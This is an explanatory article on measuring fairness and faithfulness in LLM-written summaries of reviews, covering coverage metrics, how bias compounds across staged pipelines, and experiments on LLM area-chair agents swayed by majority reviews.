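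A support score measures precision but not recall, which here means the share of the relevant facts that the summary includes. A model can therefore score well by writing a few safe sentences. To show this, *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses timing data from Formula 1 races, where a complete list of relevant facts exists. It compares six LLMs' explanations of decisions, such as when to change tyres, with the full list of facts for each decision.

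In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision (0.89) but included only 46% of the relevant facts (its recall), and it came last on a score that combined precision and recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision (0.82) but included 84% of the facts and came first. The contrast was weaker in English, where Grok 4.3 also included 84% and had the best combined score of the six models. When five models were asked to state every fact, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

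Reviews have no complete list of relevant facts because people can disagree about which points matter. Researchers must therefore estimate recall, and they need a measure for it that is separate from faithfulness. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found that AlignScore was reliable for faithfulness, but that measures of faithfulness and coverage could not replace each other.

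Some measures even penalize minority views. *OpinioRAG* (2025) uses a score called sentiment factuality, which checks whether a statement about an aspect matches the predominant sentiment in the evidence. In the shoe example, three reviews are positive about durability and two are negative, so a true sentence about the split soles would fail this check.

### Proportional representation and equal coverage

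Fairness standards for summaries apply to groups of sources, defined for example by the author's gender or by whether a review is positive or negative. Under proportional representation, which Zhang and colleagues call ratio fairness, each group's share of the summary should match its share of the source text. They contrast this with equal fairness, under which every group gets the same share of the summary regardless of its size.

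Let xₖ be group k's share of the source text, yₖ its share of the summary, and K the number of groups. Zhang and colleagues count a summary as unfair if yₖ < 0.8 · xₖ for any group. They also measure the average shortfall:

unfair error rate = (1/K) · Σ max(0, xₖ − yₖ)

If all ten shoe reviews are equally long, praise makes up 80% of the source and complaints 20%. The four-sentence summary is all praise, so it underrepresents complaints by 20 percentage points and praise by zero. The unfair error rate is the average of these two shortfalls, (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.10.

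Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, argue that this standard handles repetition badly. If eight of ten people say a shoe is comfortable, one sentence can represent all eight. Giving them 80% of the summary leads to repetition or padding. A summary can also use words such as "most" or "a few" to show how common an opinion is without giving it more space.

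Their alternative, equal coverage, requires that a source text's chance of being covered by a summary sentence should not depend on its group. Let p(d, s) be the probability that source text d supports summary sentence s. The coverage of group k is the average of this probability over all the group's texts Dₖ and all summary sentences S:

cₖ = (1 / (|Dₖ| · |S|)) · Σ p(d, s), summed over every d in Dₖ and every s in S

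The overall coverage c is the same average over all source texts. The measure is the average distance between the two:

equal coverage = (1/K) · Σ |c − cₖ|

A lower value means a fairer summary, despite the metric's name. In practice, GPT-3.5 first splits the summary into simple statements, and a filter removes those that mean nearly the same thing. A smaller language model then estimates p(d, s) by checking whether any passage of the source text implies the statement.

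For the shoe example, let p(d, s) be 1 if review d makes point s and 0 if it doesn't. The eight positive reviews make the summary's four points 16 times in total, so their coverage is 16/(8 · 4) = 0.5. The two complaints have a coverage of 0, and the overall coverage is 16/(10 · 4) = 0.4. The two groups differ from the overall coverage by 0.1 and 0.4, so the equal coverage value is (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25. The summary is therefore unfair by both standards.

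They disagree about how to fix the summary. One option is to add a fifth sentence, "Two buyers report that the sole split within a month." Another is to write only one sentence, "The shoe is comfortable, but two buyers report that the sole split within a month", which the measure would split into two statements.

| Summary | Praise / complaints | Unfair error rate | Equal coverage value |
|---|---|---|---|
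| Four statements of praise | 100% / 0% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The same four, plus the split sole | 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Comfort and the split sole only | 50% / 50% | 0.15 | 0 |

The five-statement summary scores better on proportional representation because its shares match those of the reviews exactly, but the two-statement summary scores better on equal coverage because one statement covers all eight satisfied buyers and the other covers both dissatisfied ones. On the unfair error rate, the two-statement summary scores even worse than the one that hides the defect. A buyer would probably prefer either repaired version to that one, since both contain the warning.

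Neither value shows whether a system consistently favours the same group. A system that favours praise in every summary could get the same average as one that favours praise in half of its summaries and complaints in the other half. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore added coverage parity. For each source text, they subtract the overall coverage c from the text's coverage. They then average these differences for each group across all the summaries, so that opposite errors cancel out and a consistent preference remains.

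### Measurements of fairness in opinion summaries

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues measured proportional representation in summaries by nine LLMs. The six datasets contained tweets about Claritin and about the 2016 US election, Yelp and Amazon reviews, US Supreme Court hearings, and public debates. By their 80% rule, about 75% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, compared with 39% of its summaries of Yelp reviews.

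The Amazon figure partly reflects a strict test. Each summary covered eight reviews with up to five different star ratings, and it failed if any one rating received too little space. The average shortfall was about 5.5 percentage points per rating.

Human-written summaries were no fairer. Zhang and colleagues compared them with GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews, using three methods to match words in a summary to groups of reviews. The human summaries did worse in nine of twelve comparisons. However, the three exceptions all came from the method based on BARTScore, which measures how well one text follows from another. That method's results correlated at about 0.91 with human annotations of the Claritin summaries, so it is safer to conclude that both kinds of summary often failed the standard than that the human ones were clearly worse.

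Li, Zhang and colleagues applied their coverage measures to thirteen LLMs from 2023 and 2024, using 300 sets of texts from each of five datasets. The datasets covered Amazon reviews grouped by sentiment, and tweets and news articles grouped by political ideology or by stance on an issue.

Li, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether people agreed more with equal coverage or with proportional representation. Three annotators judged 25 summaries of Amazon reviews on which the two measures disagreed. Their judgements matched equal coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8. The researchers report this difference as significant, but a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.11. The annotators also had to list all the unique opinions before judging each summary, which may have favoured equal coverage by making them pay less attention to how often each opinion occurred.

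On Amazon reviews, the models' equal coverage values ranged from 0.068 to 0.088, so a group's coverage typically differed from overall coverage by seven to nine percentage points. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) measured values of about 0.08 for three open models before training them to write fairer summaries.

Sentences picked at random from the reviews scored 0.062, lower than every LLM. A copied sentence often has support from only one review, so coverage is low for every group and the differences between groups are small. A low score can therefore reflect poor coverage of every group rather than a fairer summary.

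Which model was fairest depended on the measure. Gemma 2 27B did best on equal coverage across the five datasets, and Llama 2 70B did best on coverage parity. Claude 3 Sonnet came third on equal coverage and second on coverage parity, and the study names it the fairest overall. Larger models were usually fairer than smaller ones of the same family.

On average, the models gave too much coverage to negative Amazon reviews and too little to positive ones, but almost all of them overrepresented whichever sentiment dominated the mix of reviews. For four of the models, the table shows how many percentage points each group's coverage was above or below the overall coverage.

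| Model | Mostly negative sets: negative / positive reviews | Mostly positive sets: negative / positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.0 / −6.7 | +1.9 / −0.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | +2.3 / −3.4 | −4.9 / +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.1 / −7.7 | −1.1 / +0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +3.8 / −6.5 | −2.9 / +1.4 |

The shoe belongs in the right-hand column, where three of these four models gave complaints too little coverage. The study used equal numbers of sets dominated by each sentiment, so the overall tendency could be reversed on a site where most products have mostly positive reviews.

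### Evidence on newer models

Newer models also underrepresent minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on opinions about public questions. For two questions, the models summarised 1,000 opinions each, and the participants said whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. A model trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well the summary represented each opinion.

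Every LLM represented opinions less well when their writers saw them as unusual. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariff policy and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. A second analysis used software to find opinions with unusual content. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority group cannot explain the result.

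The groups identified by the two definitions of a minority overlapped by less than 10%. Some participants thought few people shared their view when it was in fact common, and others did not realise that their view was rare. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, with a correlation of about 0.48. If it is worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary, this would enlarge the measured gap, and the random split would not reveal it.

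*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) scored summaries of film reviews separately for groundedness and for how well they preserved disagreement. Critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. In one version of the method, software first combined the critics' opinions on each aspect, and an LLM then wrote the summary. GPT-5's summaries scored 8.7 out of 10 for groundedness and 5.4 for preserving contrasts between reviewers. Those from the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B were less well grounded, at 8.1, but preserved contrasts better, at 6.6. GPT-4.1 gave all the scores, so they are an LLM's judgement of fairness, but they show that a better grounded summary can hide more disagreement than a less grounded one.

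Fairness standards also conflict in news summarisation. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models on summarising articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, using five measures of fairness. One measure was the gap between the political leanings with the largest and smallest shares of the summary. Another was how far the shares in the summary differed from those in the sources. Improving on one of these two measures could worsen the other, and no model family did well on all five.

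The models consistently gave centrist views too little space. Medium-sized versions were usually more balanced than the largest ones, so switching to a bigger model does not reliably fix the problem. The tone towards the most frequently mentioned people and organisations was the hardest to correct, and none of the four prompts meant to reduce bias changed it much. Software assigned the political labels and judged the tone, so its errors affect all of these results.

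### Why paper reviews need more than balance

Under both standards, reviews count as opinions that deserve representation, whether or not they are right. This suits matters of taste, such as whether a shoe is comfortable, better than it suits science, where one sound criticism can outweigh many favourable comments. Li, Lau and colleagues, who built the three-stage pipeline, similarly think systems that select the most frequent opinions are less effective for scientific reviews, where a minority opinion may be well argued.

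In the leak-detection example, only the third reviewer noticed the overlap between the training and test data. If that reviewer is right, a good meta-review would focus on the overlap. It would give the two favourable reviewers much less than their share of the text and omit most of their points, so it would fail both standards. A meta-review that balanced the overlap against praise for the writing would do better on both standards but might lead the area chair to accept a flawed paper.

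Zhang and colleagues' definition allows any desired distribution, so a conference could require more space for sound criticism. Someone would then have to decide which criticism is sound, and the reviews may not contain enough information for that. If the third reviewer misread the paper, giving the objection more space would be unfair to the authors. Finding out requires checking the paper and its data, but the pipeline's prompts contain only the reviews.

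Another difficulty is that each paper has only three or four reviews, so a group may be one person, and its share can shift by a quarter or a third if one reviewer changes their mind. The standards are more informative across thousands of meta-reviews, where coverage parity could reveal that a system regularly covers critical reviewers too little. Even then, people would have to read some of the papers to find out whether the omitted criticism was correct.

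The same objection applies to product reviews that report a fact instead of a preference. If two reviewers report a split sole, eight intact pairs of shoes do not refute them. How much space the defect deserves in the summary depends on how dangerous it is and how likely it is to happen again. The number of reviews that mention it is relevant but not enough to decide this.

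## How does bias pass through the stages of a decomposed pipeline?

In a decomposed pipeline, most stages receive only what the previous stage passes on. Each stage can inherit a bias, add another, or drop a point that no later stage can restore. *PARIS* (2026), which presents a staged system for writing literature reviews, notes that if the search misses a study, the final synthesis cannot bring it back. Dividing the work reduces one kind of bias, the neglect of texts in the middle of a long input, but it does not correct a model's preferences about content or language. It can also lose an objection that only one reviewer raised, even when every sentence of the meta-review is grounded.

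### The list of aspects

Somebody chooses the aspects before the pipeline reads any review, and a comment that fits none of them has no clear way into the meta-review. In the three-stage pipeline, Li, Lau and colleagues used ten aspects for sports shoes, and none of them is price. One aspect is called "Misc", but its definition covers only reflective elements, so it does not catch comments that fit nowhere else. Unless the model applies a definition loosely, a shopper may not learn that many buyers thought the shoe was overpriced.

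The list of aspects for papers does not include overall quality. Li, Lau and Hovy included it in 2024, and it appeared in 58% of the human-written meta-reviews that their annotators marked. Without this aspect, a reviewer's overall verdict reaches the meta-review only if the model assigns it to another one.

The coverage score cannot reveal such a gap, because it checks only the listed aspects. With GPT-4o, the pipeline scored a perfect 1.00 on hotels, although the six hotel aspects don't include price either.

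The worked examples in the prompts can narrow an aspect further. Compliance is the only aspect for papers that covers ethical requirements, but the only fragment in its sample output is a complaint about unusual mathematical notation. A model that imitates the example may pick out complaints about formatting and overlook an ethical concern.

### Extraction

Li, Lau and colleagues tested the extraction stage, aspect identification, by comparing the fragments it copied out with passages that two doctoral students had marked for the 2024 study. Recall is the share of the words the students marked that the model also selected, and precision is the share of the words the model selected that the students had marked.

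| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Precision | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o missed 18% of the words the students had marked, and 73% of the words it selected were unmarked. The large Llama model selected more narrowly but missed 26%.

The low precision is less serious than it looks, because the students marked short expressions while the pipeline may copy whole sentences. If a student marks six words of a twenty-word sentence and the model copies all twenty, precision is 0.3, even though the model has added nothing false. The students also did not fully agree with each other. On reviews, their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.63 for what a judgement was about and 0.65 for the judgement itself.

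Selecting too much text can still introduce bias. The input for a paper includes the discussion, in which authors defend their work. In the sample input for the next stage, sentences such as "We believe this makes our findings generalizable" appear among the reviewers' comments. The prompt does not identify who wrote each fragment, so a model could treat an author's defence as another favourable opinion. Authors who write long rebuttals would then have an advantage.

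The recall figures are averages, so they don't show which words are missing. A model that misses 18% of the words may trim a little from every opinion or drop some opinions entirely. The loss is unfair if it falls mainly on one kind of reviewer. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 agreed moderately well with the annotators on reviews but poorly on discussion comments, perhaps because rebuttals use different language. That difference is a reason to check for uneven loss, but neither study tested whether extraction works less well for reviewers with an unusual style or those writing in a second language.

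### Consolidation and synthesis

Consolidation can merge a lone objection into the majority view. For the leak-detection paper, the model might summarise the three comments on soundness as "The experiments are convincing, though error bars would help." The first two reviewers' comments support this sentence, but it omits the third reviewer's objection about overlapping data. The worked example in the consolidation prompt, described earlier, shows the same kind of loss.

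The summaries from this stage had AlignScores between 0.82 and 0.87, so they mostly agreed with their sources, but these scores are weak evidence of whether the summaries left anything out. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research, concludes that when reviewers fundamentally disagree about a paper's contribution, LLMs often write diluted compromises instead of taking a defensible position.

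A pipeline could give more weight to well-argued objections, but the model would have to recognise them. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 and the annotators rated how convincingly reviewers had justified their judgements. On reviews, GPT-4's agreement with the annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.41, so the question is partly subjective. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to test this before relying on such weights.

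Li, Lau and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis, the last stage, covers every aspect regardless of its importance. Telling the model to weigh the aspects would help only partly, because much of the information it would need has been lost by that stage. In the worked example from the first section, the third reviewer wrote that the main result "cannot be trusted", but only the data overlap appears in the soundness summary.

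In Aghaebe and colleagues' method for summarizing film reviews, software combines the critics' opinions before an LLM writes the summary. A model first records whether each critic liked or disliked each aspect of the film. The software then looks for the overall description that differs least from the critics' records taken together, and averages the candidates if several are equally close.

Using software to combine the reviews made scores vary less across models. When five models combined the reviews themselves, their scores for preserving contrasts between critics ranged from 1.2 to 6.7 out of 10. With the software, the range was 5.1 to 6.8. The smallest Llama model's score rose most, while GPT-5's fell from 6.7 to 5.1.

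Software makes the rule for combining opinions visible, but the rule may still favour the majority. If the rule adds up the differences between a description and each critic's opinions, treating each aspect separately, the closest description is the majority's opinion on every aspect. The method also depends on the extraction step before it, and Aghaebe and colleagues note that some critics' records are incomplete because those critics do not mention every aspect.

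### What happens without a stage

Li, Lau and colleagues ran the pipeline with the large Llama model, removing one stage at a time. For papers, they also replaced the extracted fragments with fragments that people had selected. Each cell shows aspect coverage and then AlignScore, which measures how well the sources support the output.

| Version | Hotels | Sports shoes | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
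| All three stages | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.79 |
| Without extraction | 0.99 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.78 |
| Without consolidation | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.97 / 0.75 |
| Human-selected fragments | – | – | 0.97 / 0.69 |

Consolidation matters most for hotels and shoes, where each item has a hundred or more reviews. Extraction clearly improves coverage only for shoes. For papers, no version changes coverage by more than 0.01. Small differences in their support scores mean little, because the full pipeline scored 0.79 here but 0.76 in the main comparison.

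Surprisingly, fragments that people selected led to a lower support score (0.69, last row) than fragments the model selected (0.79). Li, Lau and colleagues conclude that the model's fragments are more helpful for writing faithful meta-reviews. They may be right, because a short expression is easy to misread without its context. But longer fragments also carry more of the reviewers' wording into the summary, which could raise the AlignScore even if the summary represents their opinions no better.

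The two tests also conflict. The model's selections fall far short of the human selections when those are the standard in the first test, but beat them in the second. Either the human selections are a poor standard for this purpose, or the support score depends on something other than capturing the right opinions. Either way, a high support score is not evidence that extraction found what mattered. The annotations cover only 30 papers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

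### How small losses add up

Even a modest loss at each stage can remove many points that only one reviewer makes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose such a point survives each of the three stages with probability 0.8. A point made by three reviewers survives extraction unless the model misses it in all three reviews, so its chance is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. Repetition also makes it more prominent, so suppose it survives each later stage with probability 0.98.

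| Probability that the point remains | After extraction | After consolidation | After synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by one reviewer | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.512 |
| Made by three reviewers | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.953 |

If each of 100 papers had one lone point and one shared point, the meta-reviews would omit about 49 of the lone points and 5 of the shared ones. Every remaining sentence would still be grounded, so the support score could be perfect.

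Fixing one stage is not enough, because even if extraction never missed anything, a lone point would have only a 64% chance of reaching the meta-review. For a 90% chance, every stage would have to keep the point about 96.5% of the time. The recall figures above cannot replace the invented probabilities, because those figures measure recall of words, not points.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar process, in which an employer first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. Under certain assumptions, the ratio of a qualified minority applicant's chance of being hired to a qualified majority applicant's is the product of the ratios at each stage. The same rule applies to the illustration, where the lone point's relative chance is (0.8 / 0.992) · (0.8 / 0.98) · (0.8 / 0.98) ≈ 0.54.

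A later stage can sometimes compensate for bias in an earlier one by favouring the group that lost out. But in hiring, if only one or two minority applicants get an interview, hiring all of them may not be enough to make up for the earlier bias. Compensating is even harder in a review pipeline, because the synthesis stage cannot give extra weight to an objection it never receives.

One assumption is hard to meet. The interview stage must be fair to everyone qualified for the job, including people with a poor CV. Similarly, extraction would have to be fair to every point that deserves a place in the meta-review, but the model is prompted only to judge whether a fragment concerns an aspect.

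*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that a single prompt can also underrepresent minority opinions. The illustration therefore shows how a loss can compound across stages, not that a pipeline always loses more than a single prompt.

### Why fair stages can form an unfair pipeline

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a pipeline can be unfair even if each stage passes a fairness test on its own. Their main definition of fairness requires that people who are similar with respect to a task have similar chances of each outcome.

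One of their examples is a web page with space for a single advertisement. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to advertise it to each of them with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods bids for the first person with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, because the first is more interested in its products. Each advertiser is fair by its own standard. But if the seller wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, and the second with probability 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4.

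Space in a concise meta-review is also limited. Of two equally serious objections to the soundness of different papers, one may get less coverage because its paper also attracted many comments on clarity. This could happen even if the model treats each aspect fairly on its own.

Equal averages can be misleading too. In another of their examples, everyone in group B has a 0.75 chance of success. In group A, half the members have a chance of 1 and the other half 0.5, so the average is also 0.75. If people apply twice and need to succeed only once, the success rates are 0.9375 for group B and 0.875 for group A.

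A point must pass every stage of a pipeline, which reverses the advantage. With the same probabilities at two stages, group A's points pass both at a rate of (1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.625 and group B's at 0.75² = 0.5625. Testing each stage separately on all the points would give an average pass rate of 0.75 for both groups and miss the difference.

These results apply only partly to text. Dwork and Ilvento studied systems that assign people to outcomes, and their main definition of fairness needs a measure of how similar two people are. There is no agreed measure of when two criticisms deserve equal treatment, and an LLM can reword, weaken or merge criticisms as well as keep or drop them. The theorems show that fair parts can form an unfair whole, but they don't show that a particular review pipeline is unfair. Dwork and Ilvento also found that parts which look unfair can sometimes form a fair system.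 Testing stages separately therefore can't establish whether the whole pipeline is fair, so developers need to test the complete pipeline.

An experiment with LLM agents supports this advice. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) used data on 395 students to predict who would fail mathematics. They told some agents to favour female students in borderline cases. They measured the effect by adding the fall in the predicted failure rate for women to the rise in the rate for men.

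In a design with three LLM agents using Gemini 3, biasing all three at once produced an effect of 0.366, nearly twice the 0.188 total from biasing them one at a time (0.077, 0.103 and 0.008). The design also included a conventional prediction program, and one of the agents decided the cases where the program and the LLM disagreed. According to Wu and colleagues, biasing every agent caused more disagreements, so more cases went to a deciding agent that was itself biased.

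Wu and colleagues describe this amplification as a general pattern, but their figures are mixed. The joint effect exceeded the sum for two of the five models in this design and was smaller for the other three. For Gemini 3 in a two-agent design, it was also smaller than the sum (0.497 compared with 0.704). The joint effect is therefore hard to predict from tests of single agents. The study used tables of student data and deliberately biased instructions, so its figures do not estimate the natural bias of a review pipeline.

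### The same model in every stage

Developers often use one model for the whole process. In the simulated review system of Li, Gu and colleagues, for example, a single model plays the reviewers, the authors and the area chair through five stages. Stages that use the same model have the same tendencies, so a later stage is likely to miss what an earlier one missed.

This also makes repetition less protective than the survival illustration suggests. The figure of 0.992 assumes that the model's misses in the three reviews are independent. If all three reviewers word a point in a way that the model tends to miss, the chance of extracting it could be close to 0.8, the same as for a point that only one reviewer makes.

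A shared bias can also grow from stage to stage. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) gave chains of LLM agents 70 scenarios in which three people who differed in age, gender and race competed for something such as a visa. Each agent saw the reasoning of the agents before it and stated a probability for choosing each person. Li, Gao and Wang treated equal probabilities as unbiased and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0.27 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and 0.40 for 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

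Inequality generally grew along the chain, even when the agents had different roles. In a more densely connected design, it reached 2.04 times its initial level with GPT-4o Mini alone, 1.20 times with DeepSeek R1 alone, and 1.44 times with a mixture of the two. Mixing the models thus reduced the growth compared with GPT-4o Mini alone but did not stop it.

The experiment is only loosely comparable to summarising reviews, because it forced a choice between people and one of the published prompts told the agent to consider age, race and gender. A more unequal distribution can also reflect growing confidence instead of prejudice. But one example is relevant to grounding, because each agent could cite a source that did not justify its choice. After the researchers added a sentence saying that young people often accomplish innovative things, the first agent strongly favoured the youngest visa applicant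 and cited that sentence as its reason. Later agents strengthened the preference.

### What dividing the work improves

The most direct comparison between staged and single-step summaries is in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), in which five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarised 50 European Parliament debates. The simplest method put all the speeches into one prompt. The most elaborate one summarised each speech under four headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), then summarised all the material under each heading, and then combined the results. This method is close to the three-stage review pipeline.

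To measure how well a summary represented each speaker, another model reconstructed the speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and software compared the reconstruction with the original speech. Three human experts checked 30 reconstructions, and in 96% of their judgements they found that the model had extracted the relevant information correctly.

With a single prompt, the order of the speeches affected most models' summaries. Two small models ignored many speakers in the middle of a debate. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce this bias, but dividing the work did. In the three larger models, summaries of the middle speakers improved, but those of the very first speakers became somewhat less accurate.

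Speakers of languages other than English, especially less common ones, were still at a disadvantage, and left-of-centre parties still tended to fare better. Part of the language gap may come from the official translations, since the gap also appeared when the models worked from English versions of the speeches.

This pattern fits how a pipeline works. When each speech gets its own call, its place in the debate matters less, but the same model still reads every speech, so a weakness in one language or a preference for certain content remains. Similarly, a pipeline that reads one review at a time should be less likely to overlook the seventh of fifteen, without becoming fairer to an unpopular opinion.

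The saved outputs can also show where a point disappeared. If the leak-detection meta-review does not mention the overlapping data, the area chair can look for the objection among the soundness fragments. If it is absent there, the extraction step dropped it, and if it is there but missing from the soundness summary, the consolidation step did. The area chair can then restore the objection, and the developers know which prompt to change. With a single prompt, they would have only the reviews and the final text.

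To find an omission, however, someone has to start from the reviews and follow each point forward to the meta-review. A reader who instead traces each sentence of the meta-review back to its source will find support for all of them and may never come across the missing objection. Working forward from the reviews takes time. In the 2024 study, the reviews and discussion of a paper averaged about 4,300 words, and marking the judgements in one set took about an hour.

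Software could flag every review that contributed nothing to the final text, but a person would still have to decide whether the omission matters and correct it if it does. In the hotel experiment described earlier, people with access to the intermediate outputs wrote their meta-reviews faster, but Li, Lau and colleagues did not test whether those people noticed what the pipeline had left out.

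## Do area-chair agents and panels of models correct biased reviews?

Area-chair agents and panels of models correct some faults in reviews, but not reliably. In a test of eight models, LLM area chairs often sided with three vague reviewers against one who gave specific reasons. Panels of different models find more errors in papers than any single model, but they still overlook missing information, and voting cannot remove a bias that all the models share. The experiments did not test area chairs on reviews that favoured a famous university or a certain style of English, so the evidence on such biases is indirect.

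### Three vague reviewers against one specific one

A good area chair weighs the reviewers' arguments and does not just count their votes. Ordinary decisions rarely show which an LLM does, because the majority usually has the better arguments. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built cases in which the minority has the better arguments. These cases are part of RI-Bench, a benchmark for LLMs in senior roles that must use material from others.

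They started from 118 ICLR submissions with fairly clear outcomes. The conference had accepted 58 of them, with average scores of at least 6.5, and rejected 60, with averages of at most 4.5. For each paper, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote two sets of four reviews:

- In the control set, three specific reviews supported the conference's decision and one generic review opposed it.
- In the adversarial set, three generic reviews opposed the conference's decision and one specific review supported it.

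A specific review cites details of the paper, while a generic one could apply to almost any paper. For the leak-detection paper, an adversarial set might contain three reviews that call the experiments convincing and one that names the recordings that appear in both the training and test data.

The paper and the authors' rebuttal were the same in both sets. An area-chair agent read everything and wrote a meta-review with a recommendation. A program-chair agent, which makes the final decision, then received the meta-review and the same documents. Both agents had to open the files themselves, and in a typical run they opened every one.

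The table shows how often the final decision matched the generic majority. The plain prompt gave the agents only their role and task. The other prompt added a list of duties, such as judging arguments by their evidence rather than by the number of votes. The "paper only" columns show how often the same model reached the majority's verdict when it saw no reviews.

| Model | Plain prompt | Paper only, plain prompt | Prompt with duties | Paper only, prompt with duties |
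|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 21% | 29% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 36% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 35% | 25% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 42% | 27% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 25% | 33% | 24% |
| All models | 48% | 31% | 28% | 34% |

With the plain prompt, the models followed the generic majority in 457 of 944 decisions. With the control reviews, they agreed with the majority 99% of the time. Changing the reviews was therefore often enough to reverse the verdict on the same paper.

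A model's general ability poorly predicted its behavior. GLM-5.3 ranked third among the eight models on an independent capability index but followed the generic majority most often.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Across both prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna followed a negative majority on 72% of the accepted papers and a positive majority on 15% of the rejected ones, so it would mainly harm people who submit good papers. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 16% and 50%, so it would mainly let weak papers through.

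### When following the majority is reasonable

An area chair who follows the majority is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose four reviewers judge a paper independently, each is right 70% of the time, and good and bad papers are equally common. When they split three to one, the majority is right with probability

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

An area chair with no better information should then side with the three reviews. In RI-Bench, one model wrote all the reviews as instructed, so the three were not independent evidence, but the agents had no information that would have shown this.

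The conference's decision can also be wrong. In the paper-only control, where the models saw no reviews, they disagreed with the conference on 31% of the papers. A model that ignored the reviews would therefore appear to follow the adversarial majority 31% of the time. Only the other 17 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 21) are evidence that the majority swayed the models. This excess was zero for Claude Opus 5 and about 47 points for GLM-5.3.

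Even an excess of zero is not ideal, because the adversarial set also contained a specific review that supported the conference's decision. An area chair who gave that review extra weight would follow the majority less often than someone who had read only the paper.

The models did respond to specific arguments when each side had the same number of reviews. Given two specific reviews against two generic ones, they took the specific side in 86% of cases when it supported the conference's decision, compared with 69% when they saw only the paper. When the specific side opposed the conference's decision, they took it in 51% of cases, compared with 31% from the paper alone. Specific reviews can therefore mislead a model as well as help it.

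A larger majority could outweigh this effect. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the generic side won 28% of the time when it outnumbered the other side two to one, 53% at three to one, and 62% at four to one. Removing every number from the reviews reduced how often the models followed the majority by only 3 points, so scores had little to do with the result.

It is also unclear whether the specific reviewer deserved to win. In a pilot study, two annotators read four of the papers and checked 16 points from specific reviewers and 16 from generic ones. The first annotator judged 13 of the specific points and 10 of the generic points accurate. The second judged 11 and 5 accurate, and found that another 8 of the generic points made no checkable claim. Yet when comparing the two sides as a whole, the first annotator thought the three-reviewer majority was better grounded on all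 four papers, and the second thought so on three. Four papers are too few to settle the question, but the 48% is best read as a measure of how easily reviews sway an area-chair agent, not as an error rate.

Xie and colleagues also tested real votes on 119 other ICLR submissions whose reviewers had split three to one. They kept the split and changed only which side had the specific reviews. With the plain prompt, 691 of 711 decisions stayed the same, so better arguments for the minority almost never changed the outcome. The real majority agreed with the conference on 78% of these papers, so the models may have been following either the vote or the paper itself.

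### What stated duties and a second chair add

The list of duties reduced majority following from 48% to 28%, and the average excess over the paper-only decisions disappeared. But the models also became more likely to overrule good reviews. In the control set, where three specific reviewers supported the conference's decision, agreement with the reviewers fell from 99% to 91%, and for GPT-5.6 Luna it fell from 97% to 83%.

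The longer prompt raises agreement with the conference by 20 points when a generic majority is misleading and lowers it by 8 points when a specific majority is right. As a rough estimate, it raises agreement overall only if misleading majorities make up more than 8 / (8 + 20), or about 29%, of cases. In the test with real votes, the majority opposed the conference on 22% of the papers. The models agreed with the conference in 76% to 78% of decisions whichever prompt they had, so the longer prompt brought no visible gain.

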